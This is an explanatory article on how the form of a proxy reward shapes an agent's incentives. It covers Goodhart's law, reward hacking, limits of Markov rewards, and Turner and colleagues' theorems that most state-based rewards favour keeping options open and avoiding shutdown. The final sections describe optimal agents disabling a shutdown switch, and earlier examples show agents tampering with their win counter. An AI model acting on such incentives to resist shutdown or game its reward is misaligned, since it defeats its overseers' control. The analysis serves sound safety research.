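# Rewards over states and rewards over histories: how the form of a proxy objective changes what an agent has reason to do

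## Agents, rewards, proxies and instrumental incentives

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that repeatedly observes its surroundings and acts on them, with each action affecting what it faces next. Designers often direct an agent with a reward, a number that a rule assigns to what happens. Reinforcement learning is the family of methods that train an agent to collect as much reward as it can. What people want from an agent is hard to write down, so the reward is nearly always a proxy that approximates it, and the agent optimises the proxy.

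A proxy objective can depend on the state of the world at a given moment, the sequence of the agent's observations, or the agent's actions. This choice affects whether an optimal agent has reason to keep its options open, resist shutdown, collect the same intermediate reward repeatedly, or interfere with its own scoring.

### A robot and a lamp

A very small environment is enough to introduce the vocabulary. A robot is on, next to a dark lamp. At the first step it either switches itself off or stays on. At each of *n* later steps it presses one of two buttons. If the robot is on, one button turns the lamp red and the other turns it green. If the robot is off, the buttons do nothing and the lamp stays dark. (A real robot that is off presses nothing, of course. Letting it go on choosing buttons keeps the list of actions the same in both cases, and this bit of bookkeeping matters once an objective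 takes actions into account.)

A state is a description of the situation at one moment that, together with the next action, determines the probabilities of what follows. This example needs five states: the start, off, on with the lamp still dark, on with the lamp red, and on with the lamp green. The description can omit the step number because the red button has the same effect at step 2 as at step 20. A transition function gives the probability of each possible next state for each state and action. In this example, each action in a given state always leads to the same next state. States, actions, a transition function and a rule for rewards together make up a Markov decision process, the standard model in the field. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) first sets up the process without a reward. This is useful because the environment determines what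 the robot can bring about, and different rewards can then be tried in the same environment. The paper calls a state terminal if every action leads straight back to it, so off is terminal.

An observation is the part of the situation that the agent receives, and it may not include the whole state. Suppose the robot observes only the lamp's colour after each press. Its observation history is the sequence of those colours. With two presses, this is red-red, red-green, green-red or green-green if the robot stayed on, and dark-dark if it did not. Adding the buttons pressed gives the action-observation history. This can differ between two runs with the same observation history, since a robot that is off can press red or green while the lamp stays dark. The whole sequence of events in an episode (one run, from the first choice to the last press) is called a history or trajectory. Authors differ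 on whether it includes the actions, and results can depend on which definition is used.

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Comparing policies requires a reward. The simplest kind is a Markov reward, which depends only on the current state, or on the current state, the action and the next state. Suppose the robot receives 1 for each press that leaves the lamp red and 0 otherwise. The return combines these rewards over time, and the agent is supposed to maximise it. If the return is the sum of rewards over three presses, a robot that stays on and always presses red has a return of 3, and a robot that switches itself off has a return of 0. Many researchers discount later rewards. If each reward counts nine-tenths as much as the one before, the first robot's return becomes 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. Others take the average, which here is 1. An optimal policy is one with the highest expected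 return, and staying on and always pressing red is optimal under all three versions.

Most of the theory concerns optimal policies. Turner and colleagues treat them as a reasonable formal version of "highly intelligent agents" and leave the extension to trained systems to future work. That is a large step, because training may produce an agent that falls well short of the optimum or pursues something other than its reward. A designer can use a result about optimal policies to learn which behaviour a reward favours, but needs further evidence to conclude that a particular robot will behave that way.

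### Proxies and Goodhart's law

Rewarding an agent for a red lamp might be right if the designer wants a red lamp. Usually, though, the designer wants one thing (the true objective) and the agent optimises another in its place (the proxy objective).

Designers use proxies because they cannot express the true objective in a form that a training process can use. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, that people's real preferences are expensive to collect, noisy and hard to observe, and that nobody has a simple algorithm for truthfulness or safety. So developers fit a reward model to people's choices between pairs of answers, have another AI system judge the answers, or run a program that checks the result, such as a set of tests for code. Each method leaves something out. Tests, for instance, check the final output but not how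 the model arrived at it.

Wang and colleagues write *r*\*(*x*, *y*) for the true value of an output *y* given an input *x*, and *r̃*(*x*, *y*) for the proxy reward, and call the difference *r*\* − *r̃* the proxy gap. They count a reward as misspecified when it fails to preserve the true order of preference among outputs. The order matters more than the size of the gap. If a judge scores every answer five points too high, the gap is −5 everywhere but does no harm, because the ranking of the answers doesn't change.

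The lamp shows how a sensible proxy can go wrong. Suppose the designer wants the lamp to change colour at every press, as a sign that the robot is working. Every earlier robot alternated between red and green, and some ran for longer than others, so in the designer's records the number of red steps rises almost perfectly in line with the number of colour changes. Red steps are easier to count, so the designer gives a reward of 1 for each of them. Over ten presses, an alternating robot earns 5, while the optimal robot keeps the lamp red throughout and earns 10. After the first press, its lamp never changes colour again. The correlation held among robots that alternated, but rewarding red steps removed the reason to alternate.

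*Goodhart's law* (2018), the economist Charles Goodhart's first-person account, describes how central banks in the early 1970s began using monetary targets as a means of controlling inflation. Each country tended to choose the measure of the money supply that had so far had the steadiest relationship with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdown seemed worst for the measures the banks had chosen. Goodhart said at a conference in Sydney that year that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once it is used for control. The best-known version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's 1997 article on auditing British universities, according to FORRT's glossary entry *Goodhart's Law*.

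The original claim was modest. According to the first-person account, it was a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation, and the oil shock and the inflation of 1973–74 would have disturbed the relationships anyway. Selection may explain some of the rest, because a measure chosen for looking the steadiest has probably also been lucky. But the account also gives a mechanism. When the authorities change how they control people, people change their behaviour to meet the target, and the authorities have reason to ignore this because they want to report a success.

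Something close to the first half of that mechanism happens in machine training. Wang and colleagues describe how a high proxy reward typically goes along with real quality early in training, until strong optimisation pushes the model towards kinds of output that were rare in the data used to build the evaluator, where the score comes to depend on superficial features such as length or an authoritative tone. When an agent gains proxy reward through behaviour that lowers the true objective, researchers call this reward hacking. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, argue that several distinct failures go under Goodhart's name, so the law is better treated as a warning than as an explanation.

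### Useful for almost anything

Now suppose the designer correctly rewards colour changes. The optimal robot blinks the lamp as intended. It also stays on at the first step, even if the designer would have preferred it off. The robot isn't rewarded for being on, but it has an instrumental incentive to stay on, which is a reason that exists only because staying on helps achieve the objective.

The same incentive appears if the designer rewards red, green, or a lamp that ends the episode in a particular colour, but not if the designer rewards darkness. Turner and colleagues call an action convergently instrumental when it helps with a range of objectives. Their example is Atari video games, where avoiding virtual death helps both an agent trying to finish the game and one rewarded for satisfying curiosity.

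The idea has a longer informal history. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain drives, meaning "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". These include protecting themselves, acquiring resources and protecting their goals from modification. In a 2008 conference talk, transcribed in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro made the case with a robot that has a harmless goal, playing chess. The robot can't play chess when it is off, so by its own standard almost any action that lets someone turn it off is a poor one.

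The talk's argument that real systems will come to resemble maximisers is more contestable. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will travel in circles and waste its resources, and others can exploit it. Omohundro concludes that self-improving systems will remove such flaws until they act like the rational agents of economic theory. The philosopher Nick Bostrom is less sure. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), he observes that an agent that does not expect to meet anyone who would exploit it loses little by being somewhat incoherent, and may save effort. This dispute matters for actual systems, but not for the lamp robot, which is a maximiser by assumption.

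Bostrom also gave the idea its usual name, instrumental convergence. His thesis is that some things would raise an agent's chances of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. A final goal is one that the agent values for its own sake. He lists self-preservation, keeping one's present final goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources. He dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests a felt urge. People today don't have a drive to file tax returns, for example, even though filing them is a fairly convergent goal.

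The argument for self-preservation applies only if the agent's goal extends into the future and the agent can do more to achieve it by continuing to exist. An agent with identical copies may care little whether any one of them survives. But a modest goal is less of a safeguard than it looks. Bostrom imagines an agent that has to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it can still use more resources to check the count repeatedly, as long as checking has no downside for it and some doubt remains.

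In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad divides the instrumental convergence thesis into two claims. "Goal Realization" is the claim that certain things would help with a wide range of goals, and "Goal Pursuit" is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things. Thorstad writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare.

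For optimal policies, the gap between the two claims is narrower than it looks in the bank example. If a single objective includes everything Thorstad values, robbing the bank no longer helps achieve it. By definition, an optimal policy takes any action that is necessary for the highest return on the whole objective. The gap is real for trained agents, however. Thorstad is also right that fears of AI systems disempowering humanity depend on a much stronger claim, that agents would pursue power to a catastrophic degree. The lamp robot is not an example of this, because it stays on without giving anything up and nobody resists it.

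### Two sources of unwanted behaviour

An agent can go wrong in two ways. First, the proxy may value the wrong thing, as when the designer rewards red but wants blinking. Thorstad describes a real case where a system was supposed to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one, but its reward was based on the red brick's height, and it learned to turn the red brick upright instead. Second, the objective may be good but still give the agent reason to take an intermediate step that is useful for reaching almost anything of value, as staying on is useful for blinking.

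The two can occur together. Thorstad quotes an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a superintelligent system tasked with curing cancer as fast as possible gives tumours to every living person to run more trials. The objective omits nearly everything that people care about, and human bodies are useful for reaching it. Thorstad put the plan to the language model GPT-4o, which rejected it on moral grounds, and he takes this as a sign that capable systems need not interpret goals so crudely. The rejection is some evidence that the model can recognise a bad goal, but much weaker evidence about what a policy would do after long training on a reward for speed alone.

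Omohundro's example of a chess robot separates the two sources. The robot has an internal register that counts its wins. If its objective is to maximize the number in the register, it can increase the number directly without playing chess. Omohundro's remedy is to define the objective in terms of actual wins in the world, which removes the incentive to alter the register. The robot still has reason to avoid being switched off, because it must be on to win games.

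Changing what the objective covers can therefore affect one source of trouble without affecting the other, or remove one and introduce the other. Suppose the designer of the lamp rewards each press of the red button, whatever the lamp does. A robot that is off can press the button as often as one that is on, at least under the example's assumptions, so the robot has no incentive to stay on, but the reward no longer has any connection with the lamp. The theorems and experiments on proxy objectives help to show how each source of trouble depends on whether the objective covers states, histories or actions.

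## What an objective can be defined over

A designer can score the situation at the end of a run, each situation or step along the way, or the run as a whole. An objective with a wider scope can capture more of what the designer wants, but the designer also has to specify more.

### From final states to whole histories

The simplest objective depends only on the final state. If a run passes through the states *s*₀, *s*₁, …, *s*ₙ, its value is *v*(*s*ₙ). A host who wants the kitchen clean when guests arrive at seven, and doesn't care what it looked like at five, has an objective of this form.

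When each state has a reward, the objective can be the discounted sum of the rewards for the states the agent visits: *R*(*s*₀) + *γR*(*s*₁) + *γ*²*R*(*s*₂) + …, where *γ* is the discount factor, which is 1 for a plain sum. An office manager who wants the room to be warm for as much of the day as possible has an objective of this kind.

A reward on transitions replaces *R*(*s*ₜ) with *R*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *s*ₜ₊₁), where *a*ₜ is the action, so it can depend on what the agent did and where that led. A bridge toll is a negative reward of this type, because drivers pay for crossing, not for being on either bank.

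A utility over observation histories assigns a single number, *u*(*o*₁, …, *o*ₙ), to the agent's whole sequence of observations. The number doesn't have to be a sum over steps. Similarly, a viewer's opinion of a film depends on the whole sequence of scenes, because the same scenes in a different order could make a much worse film.

A utility over action-observation histories, *u*(*o*₁, *a*₁, …, *o*ₙ, *a*ₙ), can depend on what the agent did as well as what it observed. For example, a voter may be glad that she voted for the losing candidate, even though her vote didn't change the result she saw.

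The table gives an example of each form of objective for the lamp robot, and shows how many numbers a designer would have to choose to specify any objective of that form when there are ten presses.

| What the objective scores | Numbers to choose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Final state | 3 | Whether the lamp is red at the end |
| Each state | 5 | The number of red steps |
| Each transition | 10 | The number of switches between red and green |
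| Observation history | 1,025 | Whether there was exactly one red step |
| Action-observation history | 2,048 | Whether the robot pressed the red button exactly once |

Transition rewards include state rewards, because the designer can pay the robot for arriving in a state and ignore how it got there. They also include values on the final state. If each step from *s* to *s*′ pays *v*(*s*′) − *v*(*s*), everything in between cancels and the undiscounted total is *v*(*s*ₙ) − *v*(*s*₀). All runs start in the same state, so this ranks them exactly as *v*(*s*ₙ) does. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, identify conditions on an agent's preferences under which its utility takes this form. (One consequence is that going round in a circle earns nothing overall.)

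Without discounting, state rewards alone can't distinguish histories that contain the same states in a different order. Red-green and green-red each contain one red step and one green step, so their rewards have the same sum, but they end in different colours. State rewards also can't count switches between colours, because red-green-red and red-red-green have the same number of red steps but a different number of switches.

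Utilities over action-observation histories include all the other forms here, provided that the actions and observations together reveal the states. Utilities over observation histories leave out some transition rewards, such as a reward for pressing red, because a robot's observations while it is off don't show which button it pressed.

A sum of state rewards assigns a number to the whole history of states, but that number has to be additive over steps. For example, with three presses, red-green-green and green-green-red both meet the objective "exactly one red step". The lamp is green after the second press in both runs, so they can exchange their last steps, which gives red-green-red and green-green-green, neither of which meets the objective. Under any Markov reward with a fixed discount factor, the two successful runs have the same combined return as the two unsuccessful ones, because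 the same transitions occur at the same times, so the successful runs can't both score higher than both unsuccessful ones.

### What Markov rewards cannot express

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, studied this limit systematically. They imagine a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind and has to convey it to a learning agent, Bob, through a Markov reward. Her task can take three forms:

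- a set of acceptable policies, with all other policies unacceptable
- a ranking of policies, which may leave some pairs unranked
- a ranking of trajectories, meaning sequences of states and actions of a fixed length. For example, Alice might want Bob to reach a goal safely within thirty steps or, failing that, a halfway point within twenty.

A reward expresses a set of acceptable policies if all of them are optimal from the start state and every other policy has a lower expected return. It expresses a ranking if the returns follow the same order. For each of these two kinds of task, Abel and colleagues found an example, in a particular environment, that no Markov reward can express.

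Their main example resembles "exclusive or", the logical operation that is true when exactly one of two statements is true. It has two states and two actions, and a policy is acceptable if it takes a different action in each state. Suppose a robot moves back and forth between a kitchen and a hall, starting in the kitchen, and switches on a red or a green light on each visit. The state is the room it is in. The designer wants the two rooms to have different colours but doesn't care which room gets which.

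With a discount factor of 0.9, the visits to the kitchen have a total weight of 1 + 0.9² + 0.9⁴ + …, or about 5.26. The visits to the hall have a total weight of about 4.74. These weights make up the policy's occupancy measure, which records how often the policy visits each state and takes each action there, with later visits discounted. The expected return is each reward multiplied by its weight, all added together. Writing *K* for rewards in the kitchen and *H* for rewards in the hall, the four policies have these returns:

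- red kitchen, green hall: 5.26 *K*(red) + 4.74 *H*(green)
- green kitchen, red hall: 5.26 *K*(green) + 4.74 *H*(red)
- red in both: 5.26 *K*(red) + 4.74 *H*(red)
- green in both: 5.26 *K*(green) + 4.74 *H*(green)

Whatever the four rewards are, the acceptable policies have the same combined return as the unacceptable ones. If both acceptable policies are optimal, the unacceptable ones must be optimal too. Even if the acceptable policies don't have to be equally good, they can't both beat the unacceptable ones, because their combined return would then be higher. Abel and colleagues give another task that no Markov reward expresses, in which a robot on a grid has to keep moving in the same direction, whichever direction that is.

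Some of the failures matter less. In one of their environments, an acceptable policy and an unacceptable one differ only in what they do in a state the agent never reaches. No reward separates the two, but a designer who cares only about what happens doesn't need one that does.

Abel and colleagues also tested random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, usually with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets were inexpressible, and the share rose as the acceptable policies became more different from one another. So the problem also arises outside specially constructed cases, though a random set of policies is a poor model of what people want. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, overstate the theorem by saying it holds in every finite environment. In an environment with one state, a policy is a choice of action, so the designer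 can reward the acceptable actions.

Abel and colleagues also give designers an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or determines that none exists. They tested it on a small grid with a goal and a fire, where the agent often slips sideways, using two very cautious policies as the acceptable ones. With the designed reward, a standard learning method soon found an acceptable policy. With the usual reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, it settled on slightly different behaviour. This result comes from a trained agent, but in a very small environment.

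A designer who wants one particular policy doesn't face the exclusive-or problem. Skalse and Abate (2024) note in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that a Markov reward can make any single policy optimal if the policy is deterministic and depends only on the current state. The designer can give a reward of 1 for the action that the policy takes in each state and 0 for any other. Skalse and Abate concentrate on rankings of policies instead, because training rarely finds the optimal policy in a complex environment. The reward must therefore also rank imperfect policies correctly. They examine three classes of task where a Markov reward usually can't do this.

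**Several objectives at once.** If a single Markov reward reproduces a ranking based on several rewards, then a weighted sum of those rewards does too. This rules out ranking policies by their lowest expected return across the rewards, for example. Suppose a robot decides at the start which of two plants to water for the whole run, and the chosen plant gets a return of 10 while the other gets 0. The lowest expected return is 0 if the robot always chooses the same plant and 5 if it chooses by coin toss, so the coin toss ranks above both fixed choices. No weighted sum can rank it above both, because its weighted sum is the average of theirs.

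A utility over histories has the same problem, because its expected value for the coin toss is also an average. But one plant still dies in every run, so the designer may want to reconsider. If the real aim is for the worse-off plant to do well in each run, a utility over histories can express it.

*On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 ways of specifying an objective and finds a similar limit. No function of the trajectory, even one that includes every state and action, can express the goal that a certain trajectory occur with at least 50% probability, with no preference for anything higher. If the function values that trajectory above the alternatives, the agent always has reason to make it more likely, even past 50%. The designer would have to score the policy's occupancy measure instead,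 which covers all its possible runs together.

**Aversion to risk.** Someone might prefer a certain return of 5 to a 50% chance of 11, although the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. A designer can produce this preference by taking the square root of each run's return before averaging. The certain return then scores about 2.24 and the gamble about 1.66. This is a valid utility over histories, but Skalse and Abate prove that no Markov reward has a return of this kind when the discount factor is at least 0.5. If two Markov rewards rank all sequences of states and actions in the same order, their returns can differ only by a positive factor and a constant, neither of which affects the attitude to risk. Intuitively, whether a gamble is worthwhile can depend on how much the agent has already collected, which the current state may not show.

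The proof considers every sequence one can write down, including those that are impossible in a particular environment. If the environment is a tree, with only one path to each state, a designer who knows it in detail can still apply the square root.

**What the agent could have done.** Skalse and Abate call tasks "modal" if they depend on what is possible as well as on what happens. Their example is the instruction that an agent should always be able to return to the start state. Suppose a robot goes through a door and stays in the room behind it. In one building the door stays open, and in another it locks. The robot may do and observe the same things in both, but it has followed the instruction only in the first. For any one building, the designer can write a Markov reward that penalises rooms with no way back. Except in trivial cases, no single reward works for every building. Skalse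 and Abate consider this a serious limit because reinforcement learning is meant for environments that the designer doesn't know in advance. It is less serious for a designer who has an accurate simulator and can compute which rooms have no way back.

### When a Markov reward is enough

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, found an exact condition for when a Markov reward can represent a set of preferences. They start with preferences over action-observation histories, and over lotteries in which chance decides which history occurs. Four of their axioms come from the classical theory of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern:

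- Completeness: any two lotteries are comparable, though they may be equally good.
- Transitivity: if *A* is at least as good as *B*, and *B* as *C*, then *A* is at least as good as *C*.
- Independence: mixing the same third lottery into *A* and *B*, in the same proportion, doesn't change which is better.
- Continuity: if *B* lies between *A* and *C*, some mixture of *A* and *C* is exactly as good as *B*.

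Preferences that satisfy all four have a utility *u* over histories, with a higher expected utility for a more preferred lottery. The utility can be turned into a reward by giving the agent the change in utility, *u*(*h*·*t*) − *u*(*h*), when the latest observation and action *t* extend the history *h*. Over the run, these rewards add up to the utility of the whole history. However, each reward depends on everything that has happened so far, so the reward isn't Markov.

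For a Markov reward, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom, "temporal γ-indifference". Suppose the same observation and action *t* come before two possible continuations, *A* and *B*. The axiom requires that

*u*(*t*·*A*) − *u*(*t*·*B*) = *γ*(*t*) × [*u*(*A*) − *u*(*B*)],

where *γ*(*t*) is between 0 and 1 and depends only on *t*. An earlier event can make the difference between *A* and *B* smaller, or remove it, but can't reverse it. The five axioms hold if and only if there is a Markov reward whose expected return reproduces the preferences, with a discount factor that may vary from one transition to the next. The robot with the coloured lights fails the fifth axiom. A green light in the hall is better than a red one if the kitchen light was red, and worse if it was green.

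Whether people's goals satisfy the other four axioms is a separate question. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a designer who uses a reward has to give up goals that can't be compared or measured against each other. Bowling and colleagues mention justice and mercy as possible examples of incomparable values.

### Adding memory to the state

A designer can often get around the limits of Markov rewards by adding information to the state. Suppose a robot is cleaning a room, and the state consists of the robot's position and whether the vase on the shelf is intact. If the robot breaks the vase and replaces it with an identical one, the state is the same as if nothing had happened, so no reward based only on the final state can penalize the accident. A penalty for each breakage comes closer, but it treats two breakages as twice as bad as one, when the designer only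 cares whether the vase has ever broken.

The solution is to add a memory variable *m*. It starts at 0, changes to 1 if the vase breaks, and stays at 1 whatever happens afterwards. If *b*ₜ is 1 when the vase is broken at time *t* and 0 otherwise, the rule is

*m*ₜ₊₁ = max(*m*ₜ, *b*ₜ₊₁).

The pair (*s*, *m*) still counts as a state, because updating *m* requires no information about the past beyond what the pair already contains. Finding out whether the vase has ever broken used to require the history, but now only requires checking whether *m* equals 1 in the current state. The designer can use −*m* as the value of the final state, or apply a single penalty when *m* changes from 0 to 1.

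The same approach works for the coloured lights. If the state includes the colour of the previous light, the designer can give a reward of 1 whenever the new light is a different colour. The robot also needs access to the previous light's colour. If it observes only which room it is in, its reward depends on something it can't take into account when choosing.

Representing risk aversion requires adding to the state a running total of the reward so far (and, with discounting, the weight of the next reward). Abel and Ho describe recent work that adds a similar "stock" to the state, which allows goals such as keeping a return within a certain range.

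In *Rewarding Behaviors* (1996), Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove automated the conversion with an algorithm that turns a decision process whose rewards depend on the past into an equivalent one with Markov rewards, so that standard methods can find an optimal policy. The reward machine, one of the forms that Subramani and colleagues compared, is a more recent version of the idea. It adds a finite set of memory states (two are enough for the vase example) and lets the reward depend on them.

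A designer could go further and include the entire action-observation history in the state. Every utility over such histories would then depend only on the final state. But with ten presses, the lamp robot's five states would become 4,095, one for each sequence of choices it could have made so far. The environment would become a tree in which the robot never visits the same state twice.

Even a complete memory doesn't solve every problem above. The coin toss between the plants and the wish for a 50% probability concern how a policy's runs are distributed, which a record of a single run doesn't contain. The ability to return to the start depends partly on things that never happened, so the record doesn't fully capture that either.

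### Fixing the description

So calling an objective "state-based" means little unless we know what the state includes. Keeping the vase from ever breaking is an objective about histories if the state covers only the room's present condition, but about states if the state also includes *m*. Some disagreements over whether an agent values only "future states" depend on what is included in the state.

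Once the description is fixed, however, the forms differ substantially in which runs they can value differently. An objective defined over only the final state must give two runs the same value if they end in the same state. A sum of Markov rewards must give them the same value if they contain the same transitions at the same times. A utility over histories can give each run any value. A statement about what "most objectives" favour therefore refers to a different collection of objectives in each case, so in the same environment, most objectives of one form can favour keeping options open while most objectives of another form do not.

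The state description also affects what an agent can learn. An agent that returns to a state can use its earlier experience there. If each state contains the whole history, the agent never returns to one, and its experience helps only if it can generalise from similar histories. Abel and colleagues focus on Markov rewards partly because the number of possible histories grows so fast with their length that it may not be reasonable to learn rewards over arbitrary histories.

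## Why most rewards over states favour keeping options open

The theory of instrumental convergence began with rewards over states. In a paper at the 2021 NeurIPS machine-learning conference, Turner and colleagues proved that in many environments, most such rewards make it optimal to keep options open, and often to avoid shutdown. Their argument essentially rests on counting outcomes. A robot that stays on can bring about more outcomes than one that is off, so more objectives have a best outcome that requires staying on.

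### Counting in the lamp example

Suppose the designer gives each state a fixed reward, and the return is the sum of the rewards for the states that follow the *n* button presses. The reward is *d* when the robot is off, *r* when it is on with a red lamp, and *g* when it is on with a green lamp. A robot that switches itself off receives *d* after every press, for a return of *nd*. A robot that stays on does best by keeping the lamp at whichever colour has the higher reward, for a return of *n* × max(*r*, *g*). Staying on is therefore optimal whenever the higher of *r* and *g* is at least *d*.

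Now suppose nobody knows the rewards, and treat *d*, *r* and *g* as independent draws from one continuous distribution, so that exact ties have probability zero. Each of the three is equally likely to be the largest. Darkness pays most with probability 1/3, so staying on is best with probability 2/3. The answer is the same for one press or a million, and for any shape of distribution. With *k* colours there are *k* + 1 rewards, and staying on is best with probability *k*/(*k* + 1). That is 90% for nine colours and 99% for ninety-nine. (The sum leaves out the one step when the robot is on and the lamp is still dark. That step matters once the agent discounts.)

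The count also works without probabilities. Take the rewards 3, 2 and 1 and assign them to dark, red and green in every possible way. With ten presses, the returns are:

| Dark | Red | Green | Return if off | Best return if on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 30 | 20 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 30 | 20 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 20 | 30 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 20 | 30 |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 10 | 30 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 10 | 30 |

Staying on is better in four of the six rows. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, make the same count for a simplified Pac-Man who can be killed by a nearby ghost, eat a cherry or eat an apple. Four of the six arrangements favour staying alive.

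### What "most" means

The six rows are permuted variants of one another, because they contain the same rewards and differ only in which states receive them. Turner and colleagues define "most reward functions" using families of such variants. One choice beats another for most reward functions if, in every family, at least as many variants strictly favour the first choice as strictly favour the second. The lamp environment has five states, so a full family has up to 120 variants.

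This definition is weaker than the ordinary meaning of "most", because an even split satisfies it. To show a real imbalance, Turner and colleagues add a condition under which the reverse statement is false. But the definition is also demanding, because it must hold in every family, whatever the reward values are. The theorem therefore applies even to the variants of a reward that is zero in nearly every state or takes only extreme values, as realistic rewards might.

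The definition also applies to beliefs about which reward an agent has, expressed as a probability distribution over rewards. Exchanging states in that distribution gives another distribution, and these variants can be counted in the same way. If each state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution, exchanging states changes nothing, so the family has one member. The claim about most variants then becomes a claim about probability, like the 2/3 for the lamp.

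Even if most variants favour *B* over *A* and most favour *C* over *B*, a majority need not favour *C* over *A*, because the first two majorities can consist of different variants. The count also weights every variant equally, although Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers are more likely to specify some than others.

### The exchange argument

A reward of 3 for dark, 2 for red and 1 for green makes switching off strictly better for the lamp robot. Swapping the values for dark and red makes staying on strictly better, because red is now worth 3. The same swap works on every reward that favours switching off, since it moves the largest value from dark to red. Different rewards also stay different after the swap, because repeating it recovers the original. Each arrangement of the values that favours switching off therefore has its own partner that favours staying on, so the first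 group can't outnumber the second.

The argument doesn't work in reverse, because no single exchange turns every reward that favours staying on into one that favours switching off. If green has the highest reward, exchanging dark and red leaves it highest, and the robot still has reason to stay on. Exchanging dark and green would give the robot reason to switch off in that case, but not in the case where red has the highest reward.

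The general theorem requires one choice to lead to a copy of the other choice's options, and possibly to more. An option here is a pattern of visits to states that some policy produces, such as "red at every step". One set of options contains a copy of another if exchanging certain pairs of states turns every pattern in the smaller set into a pattern in the larger one. Some patterns don't matter, such as alternating between red and green, which is never strictly better than keeping the better colour.

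Turner and colleagues illustrate this with a small network of states, which we can picture as two pairs of rooms. In the left-hand pair, a robot can wait in the first room or walk back and forth between the two, but it can't wait in the second. In the right-hand pair, it can do both and also wait in the second room. If we swap each left-hand room with its right-hand counterpart, every left-hand option becomes a right-hand one, so going right is optimal for most rewards, at any discount factor.

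They left open whether several copies produce a larger majority than one. Turner and Tadepalli proved that they do. If the larger set contains *n* suitable copies of the smaller, then in every family at least *n* times as many variants favour the larger set as favour the smaller. In the lamp example, each variant that favours switching off has two partners, one made by exchanging dark with red and the other by exchanging dark with green. No two variants share a partner, so the ratio is at least two to one. For one of the environments in the 2021 paper, the new result raises the guaranteed share from a half to three-quarters. Turner and Tadepalli also suggest, as an illustration they don't derive, that perhaps only one state-based reward in a million makes it optimal for Pac-Man to die immediately.

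### Power as average optimal value

Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and they describe keeping options open as seeking power. For a single reward function *R*, the optimal value *V*\*(*s*, *γ*) is the highest expected discounted return an agent can get from state *s*. Averaging this value over many reward functions measures how well an agent in *s* can do on average before its goal is specified.

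They make two corrections to this average. The agent has no control over the reward for the state it is already in, so they subtract *R*(*s*). The discounted sum also tends to grow without limit as *γ* approaches 1, so they rescale it:

POWER(*s*, *γ*) = (1 − *γ*)/*γ* × the average of [*V*\*(*s*, *γ*) − *R*(*s*)].

The result is a weighted average of the rewards from the next step onwards. Suppose each state's reward is an independent draw, uniform between 0 and 1, and the lamp robot can keep pressing buttons forever. Once off, it collects the same reward at every step, which averages 1/2, so the off state has a power of 1/2. A robot that is on can choose the better of two colours, and the larger of two such draws averages 2/3, so being on has a power of 2/3. At the start, all three outcomes are still available, so power approaches 3/4 as *γ* approaches 1.

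An action counts as power-seeking relative to another if it leads, on average, to states with at least as much power. By this definition, the lamp robot seeks power when it stays on, even though it gains no resources or influence over anyone. The formal term therefore includes many actions that few people would call power-seeking.

A state's power depends on which reward functions go into the average. If the only one gives 1 for being off and 0 for everything else, the off state has the most power. Turner and colleagues therefore also state their results about power as holding for most permuted variants of a distribution over reward functions.

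Optimal policies do not necessarily seek power. Turner and colleagues construct an environment with two routes. Under uniform rewards, the first leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and the second to a state with a power of 2/3, yet the first is optimal with probability only 1/3, against 2/3 for the second. The more powerful state gives access to every long-run outcome that matters at the other state, plus at least one more, but for most rewards going through it is a detour.

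### The long run and shutdown

Exact copies are hard to find, because the options have to match at every step. A weaker condition is enough if the agent maximises its average reward over unlimited time. No finite stretch of steps affects that average, so only the agent's final destination matters, which is either a state where it stays or a cycle it repeats. Turner and colleagues prove that for most rewards, such an agent does at least as well by ending up in the larger of two sets of destinations. The larger set must contain a copy of the smaller, and neither may share states with the other destinations that matter.

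As a result, if there are at least two states where the agent could stay for ever, then for any one of them, most rewards make it optimal to end up elsewhere. With three or more such states, the imbalance is strict. The agent may still pass through a given state, as a robot might pause in the middle of a room on its way to somewhere better. But the agent can't pass through a terminal state, because it could never leave. So if shutdown is terminal and the agent could otherwise settle in many different states, most rewards give it reason to avoid shutdown altogether.

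Suppose turning left in Pac-Man means immediate death, while the other directions leave thousands of final states reachable. Most rewards over the game's states then favour not turning left, even though few of them resemble the game's real score.

*Generalizing the Power-Seeking Theorems*, a post about an earlier version of this work, quotes the result that when an agent will be shut down unless it acts, preventing the shutdown can be optimal "no matter how complex the preventative action". Suppose someone will switch off the lamp robot unless it first spends a hundred unrewarded steps disabling the switch. Those steps don't affect its average reward over unlimited time, so resisting is optimal for the same two-thirds of rewards as before.

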